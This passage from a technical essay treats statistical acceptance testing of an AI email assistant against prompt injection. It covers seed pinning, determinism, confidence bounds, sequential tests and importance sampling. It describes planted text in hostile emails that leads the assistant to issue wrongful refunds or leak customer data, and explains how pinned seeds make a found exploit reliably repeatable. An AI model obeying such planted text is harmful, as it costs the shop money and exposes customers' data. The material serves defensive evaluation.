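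For a fixed batch, the calculations in a typical language model repeat exactly. Many engineers had blamed differing outputs on parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, the answer was identical every time. A tester who has a server to themselves can wrongly conclude that the assistant is deterministic, because the batch size never changes. The outputs vary only when customers' emails start arriving together and the batch size changes.

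Rounding also matters above temperature zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities of four models while varying the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Fixing the seed is therefore not enough for an exact replay, because it fixes the random number used for each draw, and the same number can select a different token if the probabilities have moved slightly.

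### Making outputs repeatable, and the cost

Batch invariance means that a request gets the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it by rewriting the operations that involve long sums so that they always add numbers in the same order.

To test the change, its researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the ordinary software, they got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

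Adding in a fixed order is slower because it rules out some ways of keeping every core busy. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published later the same month, describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The mode increased running time by about 34% on average, compared with about 62% for the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab. In tests of 50 runs each, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. At release, the deterministic mode did not support models that split their network into specialised parts, as many of the largest do, or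 models spread over more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. According to Gond and colleagues, vLLM, another widely used serving program, has also adopted batch invariance.

Gond and colleagues object that this approach slows down every request on the server, including those that don't need to be repeatable. In one of their tests, SGLang was processing eleven requests, only one of which had to be repeatable. Switching to the deterministic mode cut its output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

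Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens the ordinary, fast way. It then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. LLM-42 keeps the tokens that match until the first mismatch, where it takes the recalculated token, discards everything after it and continues from there. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. Only requests marked as needing repeatable output go through the check, so a shop could use it for test runs without slowing its customers' emails much.

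None of these methods makes outputs match across different hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another GPU or software version. An auditor who wants to reproduce the shop's results exactly will need the same hardware and software versions, which is another reason to record them.

### What hosted services promise about seeds

A company that uses a model through a provider's interface controls neither the batches nor the hardware. Some providers let customers send a seed with each request but don't guarantee identical output. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice changes on OpenAI's side, but its documentation as of November 2025 promised only "mostly consistent" output. Hydari and Iqbal (July 2026) also describe such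 controls as best-effort, because the provider can change its infrastructure. Providers may also release a new version of a model under the same name.

With a hosted model, the shop may never be able to reproduce a failure, so it should save the evidence when the failure happens. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full text the model received, its output, each tool command and its result, any retries, and the filters' decisions. If the provider supplies a fingerprint, the shop should also save it with every trial. If the fingerprint changes during a test, the trials before and after the change may have tested different components.

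### What a pinned seed is good for

Seed pinning means running a component with the same seed every time. If the numerical conditions also match, the tester can replay a finding. For example, if trial 412 ended in a wrongful refund, a developer can rerun it and see which token led to the refund command. The shop can also show the run to the model's supplier, who might otherwise dismiss the problem because they couldn't reproduce it.

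Pinning also makes exact regression tests possible. These check that a change to the software has not broken something that worked before. If a programmer tidies the code that extracts order numbers, the assistant's outputs under the old seeds should stay the same, and any difference is an unintended effect of the change. An auditor can also use the seeds to rerun some trials from the shop's record and compare the outputs with the reported ones.

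A replay is much weaker evidence that a fix works. Suppose a planted text succeeds 20% of the time, and the shop adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions to stop it. The new sentence changes the token probabilities, so running the old seed again is in effect a new draw. Even if the sentence doesn't help, the run will pass about 80% of the time. To tell whether the fix helped, the tester has to compare failure rates over many seeds before and after the change.

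### One seed is one draw

If the assistant fails on a hostile email 20% of the time, an acceptance test that pins a single seed has an 80% chance of passing, and every rerun with that seed will then pass too. A report of 100 passes in 100 such runs would contain no more information than one trial. If the seed isn't pinned in service, one in five copies of that email would still cause a failure.

With 100 different seeds, the tester would expect about 20 failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in five billion. The test remains reproducible if the tester records each trial's seed.

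A supplier should not be allowed to choose the seeds after seeing the results. If a test has ten hostile emails and the assistant fails on each one 20% of the time, it has about an 11% chance of passing all ten with any given seed. A supplier who keeps trying seeds would therefore need about nine attempts on average to find one that gives a perfect score. The shop can prevent this by generating the list of seeds itself after the supplier has handed over the final version.

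### Pinning the seed in production

A shop might try to make the model behave in service as it did in the test by fixing the same seed in both. Every email that passed the test would then pass again in service, provided the software is batch-invariant, the hardware is the same, and everything else the model reads is the same.

But pinning would make the output certain only for the exact emails the shop had tested, and customers will rarely send those. Changing a name or a single word alters the token probabilities, so the output for the changed email is in effect a new draw. Over many different emails, the pinned assistant would fail about as often as an unpinned one.

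But attackers can send the same email as often as they like. Suppose a type of planted text has a 20% chance of success however the attacker words it. Without pinning, an attacker whose wording worked once can send 100 more copies and expect about 20 to succeed. With pinning, about one wording in five works every time, so the attacker needs five attempts on average to find one, and then all 100 copies succeed. Joshi and colleagues also raise this objection, arguing that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once found.

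Pinning would also undermine the shop's acceptance criterion, which allows the attacker 25 practice emails for each planted text. Suppose the assistant just meets the tolerance and fails 0.1% of the time on every wording. Without pinning, the practice emails don't help the attacker, because no wording is better than another. With pinning, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5%

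and the attacker can then repeat that email with certainty. An attacker who practises first would succeed about 25 times as often as the tolerance allows.

Exact repetition may be harder in practice. If the assistant also reads the date, a message number or the status of an order, a second copy of the email gives the model a slightly different input and so a new draw. That weakens the attack, but it also removes the predictability the shop wanted from pinning the seed. Temperature zero with batch-invariant software has the same drawbacks as a pinned seed because it also gives one fixed output for each input.

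A better arrangement is to generate a new seed for every email and store it in the log. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, so a shop running its own model can do this. Outputs then vary as they did in the test, but the shop can still replay any disputed refund. The seeds should be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the next seed and had a copy of the assistant could search privately for a wording that succeeds with that seed.

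### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic output should not be the normal way to run or evaluate language models. A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and software that always returns one of them hides the rest. They distinguish three levels of stability:

| Level | What stays the same | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
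| Bitwise | Every character of the output | The same email always gets the same reply and the same tool commands |
| Distributional | How often each kind of outcome occurs | The rate of wrongful refunds is the same from one test to the next and from one server to another |
| Semantic | The meaning of the output or the result of the task | Replies differ in wording, but the customer gets the same decision |

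A component can have one kind of stability without another. A bitwise stable assistant might always handle one email safely and always fail on a paraphrase of it. Another assistant might word every reply differently but fail at a steady rate. The shop's criterion limits a rate, so the approval depends on distributional stability. Bitwise stability is useful for replaying individual runs.

In their safety experiments, Joshi and colleagues compare two ways of testing models with harmful requests. One takes a single reply at temperature zero. The other samples eight replies and counts the attack as successful if any of the eight is harmful. Their results for four of the seven models are:

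| Model | One reply at temperature zero | Any of eight sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

They conclude that tests at temperature zero create an illusion of safety, and that the illusion is greatest for the most capable models.

The caption attributes these findings to "our simulations", so it is unclear whether they are measurements of the models. The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of attempts. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill had the same chance of a harmful reply on every request, a rate of 28% in eight attempts would mean about 4% per attempt, only slightly more than the 3% at temperature zero. The rate per attempt could be much higher if the risk is concentrated in a few requests, but the table doesn't show whether it is.

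The claim about capable models also depends on how Joshi and colleagues measure the illusion. They divide the gap between the two rates by the rate for eight replies. From Mistral-7B onwards, the gap stays between 25 and 27 percentage points, and the ratio rises because the overall risk falls.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply when it samples, but its reply at temperature zero is safe. A test at temperature zero will show no risk, yet an attacker who gets sixteen sampled replies has about a 15% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. A shop makes this mistake if it tests its assistant at temperature zero and then runs it at a higher temperature. If the assistant also runs at temperature zero in service, the test at least examines the outputs that attackers will get.

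Deterministic software and temperature zero are different things, though much of the paper treats them as the same. Batch invariance removes the rounding differences but leaves the sampling in place. For example, SGLang's deterministic mode adds a random amount, calculated from the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed therefore always give the same token, while different seeds give the usual spread of outputs.

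Random sampling can be exactly reproduced, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. The shop can therefore run a hostile email with 1,000 recorded seeds, calculate a failure rate, and later reproduce any of the runs.

Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They call for fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples in evaluations, and they consider deterministic output essential for regression tests, forensic work and some audits. The remaining dispute is mainly about the default for ordinary service, where the danger of repeatable exploits is a good reason for the shop to let the seed vary.

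Yuan and colleagues likewise advise evaluators with enough resources to sample repeatedly and report an average with error bars, and to use 32-bit calculations if they must rely on one run at temperature zero. They warn that rounding differences add to the spread in repeated runs, so the results may overstate the model's own uncertainty. That is a nuisance for a researcher comparing two models, but the shop has less reason to remove those differences from its test, because its customers' emails will pass through the same busy servers.

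## How many trials, and what they show

To accept the email assistant, the shop needs evidence, at 95% confidence, that the assistant fails on at most 0.1% of hostile emails. A short calculation gives the number of trials required if each trial uses a fresh email from the agreed population and the grader marks each result correctly.

### Trials without a failure

A component with failure probability p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability

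(1 − p)ⁿ

The simplest plan accepts the component only if all n trials pass. To keep the chance of false acceptance at or below 5%, the tester chooses n so that a component exactly at the tolerance τ would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ)

Components above the tolerance pass even less often.

| Tolerance | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
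|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The shop therefore needs to test 2,995 hostile emails without a failure, whether it receives 200,000 emails a month or two million. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance makes the test about ten times as long, so very small tolerances soon become impractical to test.

The cost depends mainly on the agent. The experiments in *AgentAssay* took 7,605 trials and cost $227, or about 3 cents a trial. At that price, the shop's test would cost about $90. The same paper puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the same test would cost between $15,000 and $45,000.

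The 95% means that the test would fail about 95% of assistants that were exactly at the tolerance. It is not the chance that an assistant with a clean test is within the tolerance, because that chance also depends on how good such assistants usually are.

The 3/n approximation follows from the same calculation. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30.

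Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After n clean trials, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, so a tester who uses it by mistake would need 3,688 clean emails instead of 2,995.

### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

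Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% tolerance from 299 to 473.

*AgentAssay* uses the Wilson interval for everyday work and keeps Clopper–Pearson for formal guarantees. The choice matters when failures are rare. With a one-sided Wilson bound, the shop could stop after 2,703 clean trials, but an assistant with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% would pass that test 6.7% of the time, more often than the criterion permits.

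Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use in their certification procedure, gives a much looser bound:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln 20 / 2n)

Under Hoeffding's inequality, 2,995 clean trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 2.2%, and a tolerance of 1% needs 14,979 clean trials. The inequality requires so many because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, including scores that vary far more than rare failures do. It suits tests that award partial marks, but the exact binomial bound is better for pass-or-fail trials.

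### The risk of rejecting a good component

An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a test plan accepts a component against the component's true failure probability. These are points on the curves of two plans for a tolerance of 1%:

| True failure probability | Chance of acceptance: 299 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of acceptance: 773 trials, up to 3 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
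| 0.01% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Both plans limit false acceptance to 5%, but they reject good components at very different rates. A component with a failure probability of 0.2%, one fifth of the tolerance, fails the 299-trial plan about 45% of the time. To pass that plan 95% of the time, a component would need a failure probability 58 times lower than the tolerance.

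Factories have used such curves for decades. A buyer who cannot inspect every bolt in a delivery inspects a sample and accepts the delivery if the sample contains few enough defects. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the most defects allowed in the sample. Manufacturers call the chance of false rejection the producer's risk and the chance of false acceptance the consumer's risk.

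Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, applied the method to US military acceptance tests. He objected that these tests often specified only one required figure. With a required success rate of 90%, 50 trials and a consumer's risk of about 10%, a tester can allow one or two failures. A system with a true success rate of 95% then passes only 28% of the time if the tester allows one failure, and 54% if the tester allows two. Truett advised agencies to specify both a performance level that should pass and one that should fail, and to use those to choose the sample size and the number of allowed failures.

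The shop could decide that an assistant with a failure probability of 0.1% should nearly always fail and one with 0.02% should usually pass. All of these plans limit false acceptance to 5%:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of rejecting an assistant with a failure probability of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 45% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 25% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 13% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 7% |

The longest plan is an easy choice at 3 cents a trial, but at $10 a trial it costs about $48,000 more than the shortest, and the shop might prefer to risk rejecting a good assistant.

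Allowing some failures is awkward in a security test, because the shop should still try to stop any planted text that works. If it does so by rewriting the assistant's instructions, the earlier trials no longer count towards a bound on the failure rate.

Truett notes that these curves apply only if all trials come from the same population under the same conditions. Bolts in a delivery meet that requirement fairly well, but hostile emails meet it only while attackers keep sending the same mix of emails that was used in the test.

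Separate limits for each attack type make false rejection more likely. With five types, the assistant must complete 2,995 trials of each without a failure. An assistant with a 0.01% chance of failure per trial on every type passes any given test 74% of the time, but passes all five only 22% of the time. The shop doesn't need a higher confidence level for each type, because an assistant that exceeds the tolerance on any type has at most a 5% chance of passing that type's test.

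When a calculation combines several bounds, an error in any of them can make the result wrong. *agent-risk* (2026), which describes a test for certifying changes to AI agents, estimates two quantities from a log and gives each Clopper–Pearson limit half of the permitted error probability, so that both limits hold together at the intended confidence level.

### Stopping early and testing again

All of these bounds assume that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that an ordinary confidence interval can fail if the results influence when the test stops. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the same warning about continually updated intervals.

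A tester can unintentionally invalidate the bound by extending a test after seeing failures. For a tolerance of 1%, say, a tester plans 299 trials and sees one failure. Since 473 trials with one failure would also support 1%, the tester runs 174 more. After a second failure the tester continues to 628 trials, and after a third to 773. Each of the four plans, if chosen in advance, would falsely accept a component with a true failure rate of 1% in 5% of tests. A tester who extends the test this way will accept that component almost 11% of the time, because it has four chances to pass.

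Retesting weakens the test more. A component with a 1% chance of failing each trial has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial plan. If its supplier may submit it ten times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 40%, and with fourteen submissions it is more likely than not to pass. The supplier's final report would still accurately show 299 trials without a failure.

Small changes between submissions don't remove the problem if they don't affect security. The shop can set aside part of the 5% for each new version, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each one after that. The chance of ever accepting a version above the tolerance then stays below 5%, however many the supplier submits. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the first version needs 3,688 clean trials, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073.

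Once a component has failed more often than the plan allows, further trials cannot change the verdict, so the tester can stop early, reject the component and save the money.

### Tests that permit a check after every trial

Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, when factories wanted to inspect as few items as possible. The test in Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares two possible failure probabilities, here p₀ = 0.02% for a good assistant and p₁ = 0.1% for one at the tolerance. After n trials with k failures, the tester calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

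ratio = (p₁ / p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each pass multiplies the ratio by about 0.9992, and each failure multiplies it by 5. If a is the intended chance of false rejection and b the intended chance of false acceptance, the tester accepts the component once the ratio falls to b / (1 − a) and rejects it once the ratio reaches (1 − b) / a. With a = 10% and b = 5%, these limits are 0.0556 and 9.5.

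An assistant with no failures passes after 3,611 trials, fewer than half of the 7,752 in the longest fixed plan. Two failures within about the first 1,200 trials lead to rejection. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the true failure probability is either p₀ or p₁.

If the true value lies between them, the test can run for a long time. The shop can set a maximum number of trials and refuse to accept an assistant that reaches it without a verdict. *AgentAssay* uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. Wald's limits are approximate, so with these settings the chance of false acceptance could be as high as 5.6%.

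Newer methods remove that approximation and let the tester stop for any reason, including an exhausted budget. Statisticians call them anytime-valid. Hsu and Shekhar describe one that works like a betting game. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the assistant is better than the tolerance. Each trial multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(τ − x)

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester sets the stake λ before each trial, anywhere from 0 to 1 / (1 − τ). If the assistant's failure probability is τ or higher, the bets are fair at best and the capital cannot grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, it then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The tester accepts the assistant if the capital reaches 20.

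With the highest stake, a single failure reduces the capital to zero, and without failures the capital reaches 20 at trial 2,995, as in the zero-failure plan. With a stake of 0.8, a pass multiplies the capital by 1.0008 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2008, so the assistant can recover from a failure.

The table follows both tests through one run, in which the assistant fails on the 800th email and on no other:

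| After trial | Failures so far | Wald's ratio | Betting capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| 800 | 1 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| 5,623 | 1 | 0.0555 (accept) | 18.0 |
| 5,755 | 1 | | 20.0 (accept) |

The zero-failure plan would have rejected this assistant at trial 800. A plan that allowed one failure from the start would have accepted it at trial 4,742, about a thousand trials sooner than the betting test. The betting test needs the extra trials because it lets the tester stop at any point.

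The tester can also play the game against every possible tolerance at once. The tolerances for which the capital has not yet reached 20 form a confidence set that is valid after every trial. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a similar product of bets to decide when a language model's answers are safe enough to act on, and credits the proof to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024).

The 5% limit applies only to one continuous record. It no longer holds if a supplier resets the capital to 1 after a bad start, because that is retesting until the component passes.

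Hsu and Shekhar also tried to reduce the number of trials by using older models' results to choose the most informative questions for a new model. Choosing questions at random did better on some of their synthetic datasets. Random choice is also easier for the shop to defend, because a supplier cannot dispute how the tester picked the emails.

### Repeated runs of one input

Repeated runs of one hostile email share the same planted text, so they tend to pass or fail together and reveal little about other emails. If a team runs 100 emails 30 times each and reports 3,000 trials, that total only appears to be enough for a tolerance of 0.1%.

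The intraclass correlation ρ measures how closely the runs of one input agree. In the terms of Wang's variance formula,

ρ = variance of p(x) across inputs / total variance

If every email has the same failure probability, ρ is 0 and each repeated run counts as an independent trial. If each email either always fails or never does, ρ is 1 and repeated runs add no information.

With m runs of each input, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

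design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes this formula from Kish's 1960s work on surveys, in which people from the same neighbourhood gave similar answers. With 30 runs per email and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 trials carry as much information as about 194 independent ones. The confidence interval is almost four times as wide as it would be if all 3,000 were independent. Even unlimited runs on the same 100 emails would carry no more information than 200 independent trials.

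A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Its agents ran up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses 52,500 judgments by seven open models of whether an answer matched a reference. On the part of its benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten judgments of one item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither experiment involved planted text, so the shop would have to measure the correlation for its own attacks.

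If all 3,000 trials pass, the shop has no failures from which to tell whether they cluster in a few emails. The cautious approach is to count each email once, for a total of 100 independent trials, which supports a tolerance of only about 3% whatever the correlation is. Using the figure of 194 requires the shop to know that the correlation is no higher than 0.5.

With a fixed budget, a tester therefore gets a more precise estimate by running new inputs than by repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which 400 runs spread over 100 questions produce a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10. Another formula in their paper divides by the total number of runs as if all were independent, which would make the interval too narrow for any claim about new questions.

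Different inputs can also be too similar to count as independent trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Counting all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and grouping the translations raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. The shop would make the same mistake if it wrote 100 planted texts, pasted each into 30 customer emails, and counted the results as 3,000 independent trials. To use the figure of 2,995, it needs a new customer email and a newly drawn planted text in every trial.

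### NIST's mixed models

A test on a fixed list of emails can measure how often the assistant fails on that list and estimate how often it would fail on similar emails. NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), formalises this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the similar questions that the test might have included. The shop's criterion concerns generalized accuracy.

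They recommend generalized linear mixed models, which many sciences already use for grouped data. In a simple version,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results of all models and questions together. Each model's results then help estimate how hard the questions are for the other models.

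Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the 95% confidence intervals on one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The estimated accuracies were similar whichever method the evaluators used, but the widths of the intervals differed:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
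|---|---|---|
| Simple average over questions | Much wider than necessary | Valid, but the widest |
| Average using several runs per question | Valid and narrower | Narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest |

Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population of questions.

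The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, performance on the penguin task varied more between questions, but answers to the same question varied less between runs. An evaluator would therefore learn more from extra runs on the fallacy task and from extra questions on the penguin task.

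The narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions. The evaluator can check some of these against the data when a benchmark has plenty of right and wrong answers. But if a security test produces no failures, the data can't show how the risk varies between emails, so a mixed model's bound would come largely from the assumed bell curve. The shop could use a mixed model for mistakes with genuine customers, which are common enough to fit one, and keep the exact bound for wrongful refunds.

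### How consistent current agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests comprised 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation in which agents serve airline customers and can issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it.

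One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and the agents' ability to predict their own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways.

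Safety, scored separately, improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the failure the shop worries about.

The study did not include attacks, so it does not show how often planted text would succeed. Its consistency score is also crude. An agent whose chance of success is exactly one half should score 0, but with only five attempts, chance alone gives it an average of 0.2. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts scores 0.996, almost the same as one that never fails. With 26 airline tasks, even a perfect record would support a tolerance no tighter than about 11% for similar tasks.

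Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guidance on benchmark tests. NIST's draft had treated the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or unpredictably on many, but spending the budget on new inputs still gives the best estimate of the average failure rate.

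The shop can do both by running 2,995 different emails once each for the verdict, then rerunning any that fail. If a planted text succeeds in 90 of 100 reruns, the developers have a specific weakness to repair. If it never succeeds again, the failure was probably a rare output, and other emails may carry a similarly small risk. The reruns help diagnose failures but do not count towards the 2,995.

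## Failures too rare to appear in the test

The shop can afford the 2,995 clean trials that its 0.1% tolerance requires. But it might want a stricter limit for disclosures, such as one in a million per hostile email. The same calculation would then require about three million clean trials, which would cost $90,000 at 3 cents a trial or $30 million at $10. Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago, with even stricter limits.

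### The limits of reliability testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. Their example was a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester would have to wait a very long time to see even one failure:

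| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use a program's record of failures and repairs to predict its future failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation limit, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

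Testing takes less time for systems that receive few inputs. A flight computer processes ten or more a second, so it has many chances to fail on each flight. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. The email assistant is closer to this case, because it might receive only 100 hostile emails a month and the shop can test far more than that in a day.

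Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test should lead someone to believe if they had no earlier evidence about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only about a one in a thousand chance of a million failure-free hours. The test must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to give an even chance of another billion.

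A developer's good record provides only limited assurance about the next system. By a similar calculation, a method that has produced ten successful systems out of ten has about an 8% chance of failing on the next.

Aviation regulators responded by leaving a numerical target for failure probability out of DO-178, their guidance for airliner software. They concluded that no available method could measure the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so the guidance called for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still required a very low failure probability but certified systems by a method that could not demonstrate it.

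*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate an operator can justify claiming for any single computer-based safety system. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act. To support such a claim, the operator must show excellent development work and commission independent checks, and ONR highly recommends statistical testing. If the most important safety functions need several different systems and one uses a computer, another should work without one. The shop could similarly use conventional code to block some disclosures, so that it doesn't need a one in a million failure rate from the model alone.

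Computers can now simulate much longer tests. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that longer tests shift the doubt to the test equipment and the rule for judging outputs. If the shop's grader always overlooks one kind of disclosure, three million trials will not reveal it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by drawing outputs from a distribution in which the failure is common, then correcting for the change. If p(y) is the probability of output y from the real component and q(y) its probability from an altered copy, the estimate from n runs of the copy is

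(1/n) Σ [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

where h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose the assistant discloses customer data in one out of 10,000 runs on a certain hostile email. In 0.008% of runs it copies an address into its reply, and in 0.002% it attaches someone's order history. A tester builds an altered copy that does the first in 40% of runs and the second in 10%. Both failures are 5,000 times as common in the copy, so each counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. In 1,000 runs the copy fails about 500 times, and the estimate is

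500 / 5,000 / 1,000 = 0.01%

The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to match that precision, and 1,000 ordinary runs would produce no failures 90% of the time.

A poorly chosen copy can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose another copy attaches an order history in half its runs but copies an address in one in a million. Each order-history failure counts as 1/25,000 of a failure, so 1,000 runs will usually give an estimate of about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. About one test in a thousand will include an address failure, which counts as 80 failures and raises the estimate to about 8%. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one or two will almost certainly get the low figure, with no sign that it is wrong.

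A copy of the component altered for importance sampling can't make every output more likely, because its probabilities must add up to one. If the copy makes an unknown failure less likely, the tester is less likely to find that failure than with ordinary trials. Importance sampling therefore can't give a tighter upper bound on the failure probability than ordinary trials unless the tester can justify assuming that the copy covers every important way of failing.

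### Importance sampling in language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often ordinary sampling misses rare failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One reply at temperature zero | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
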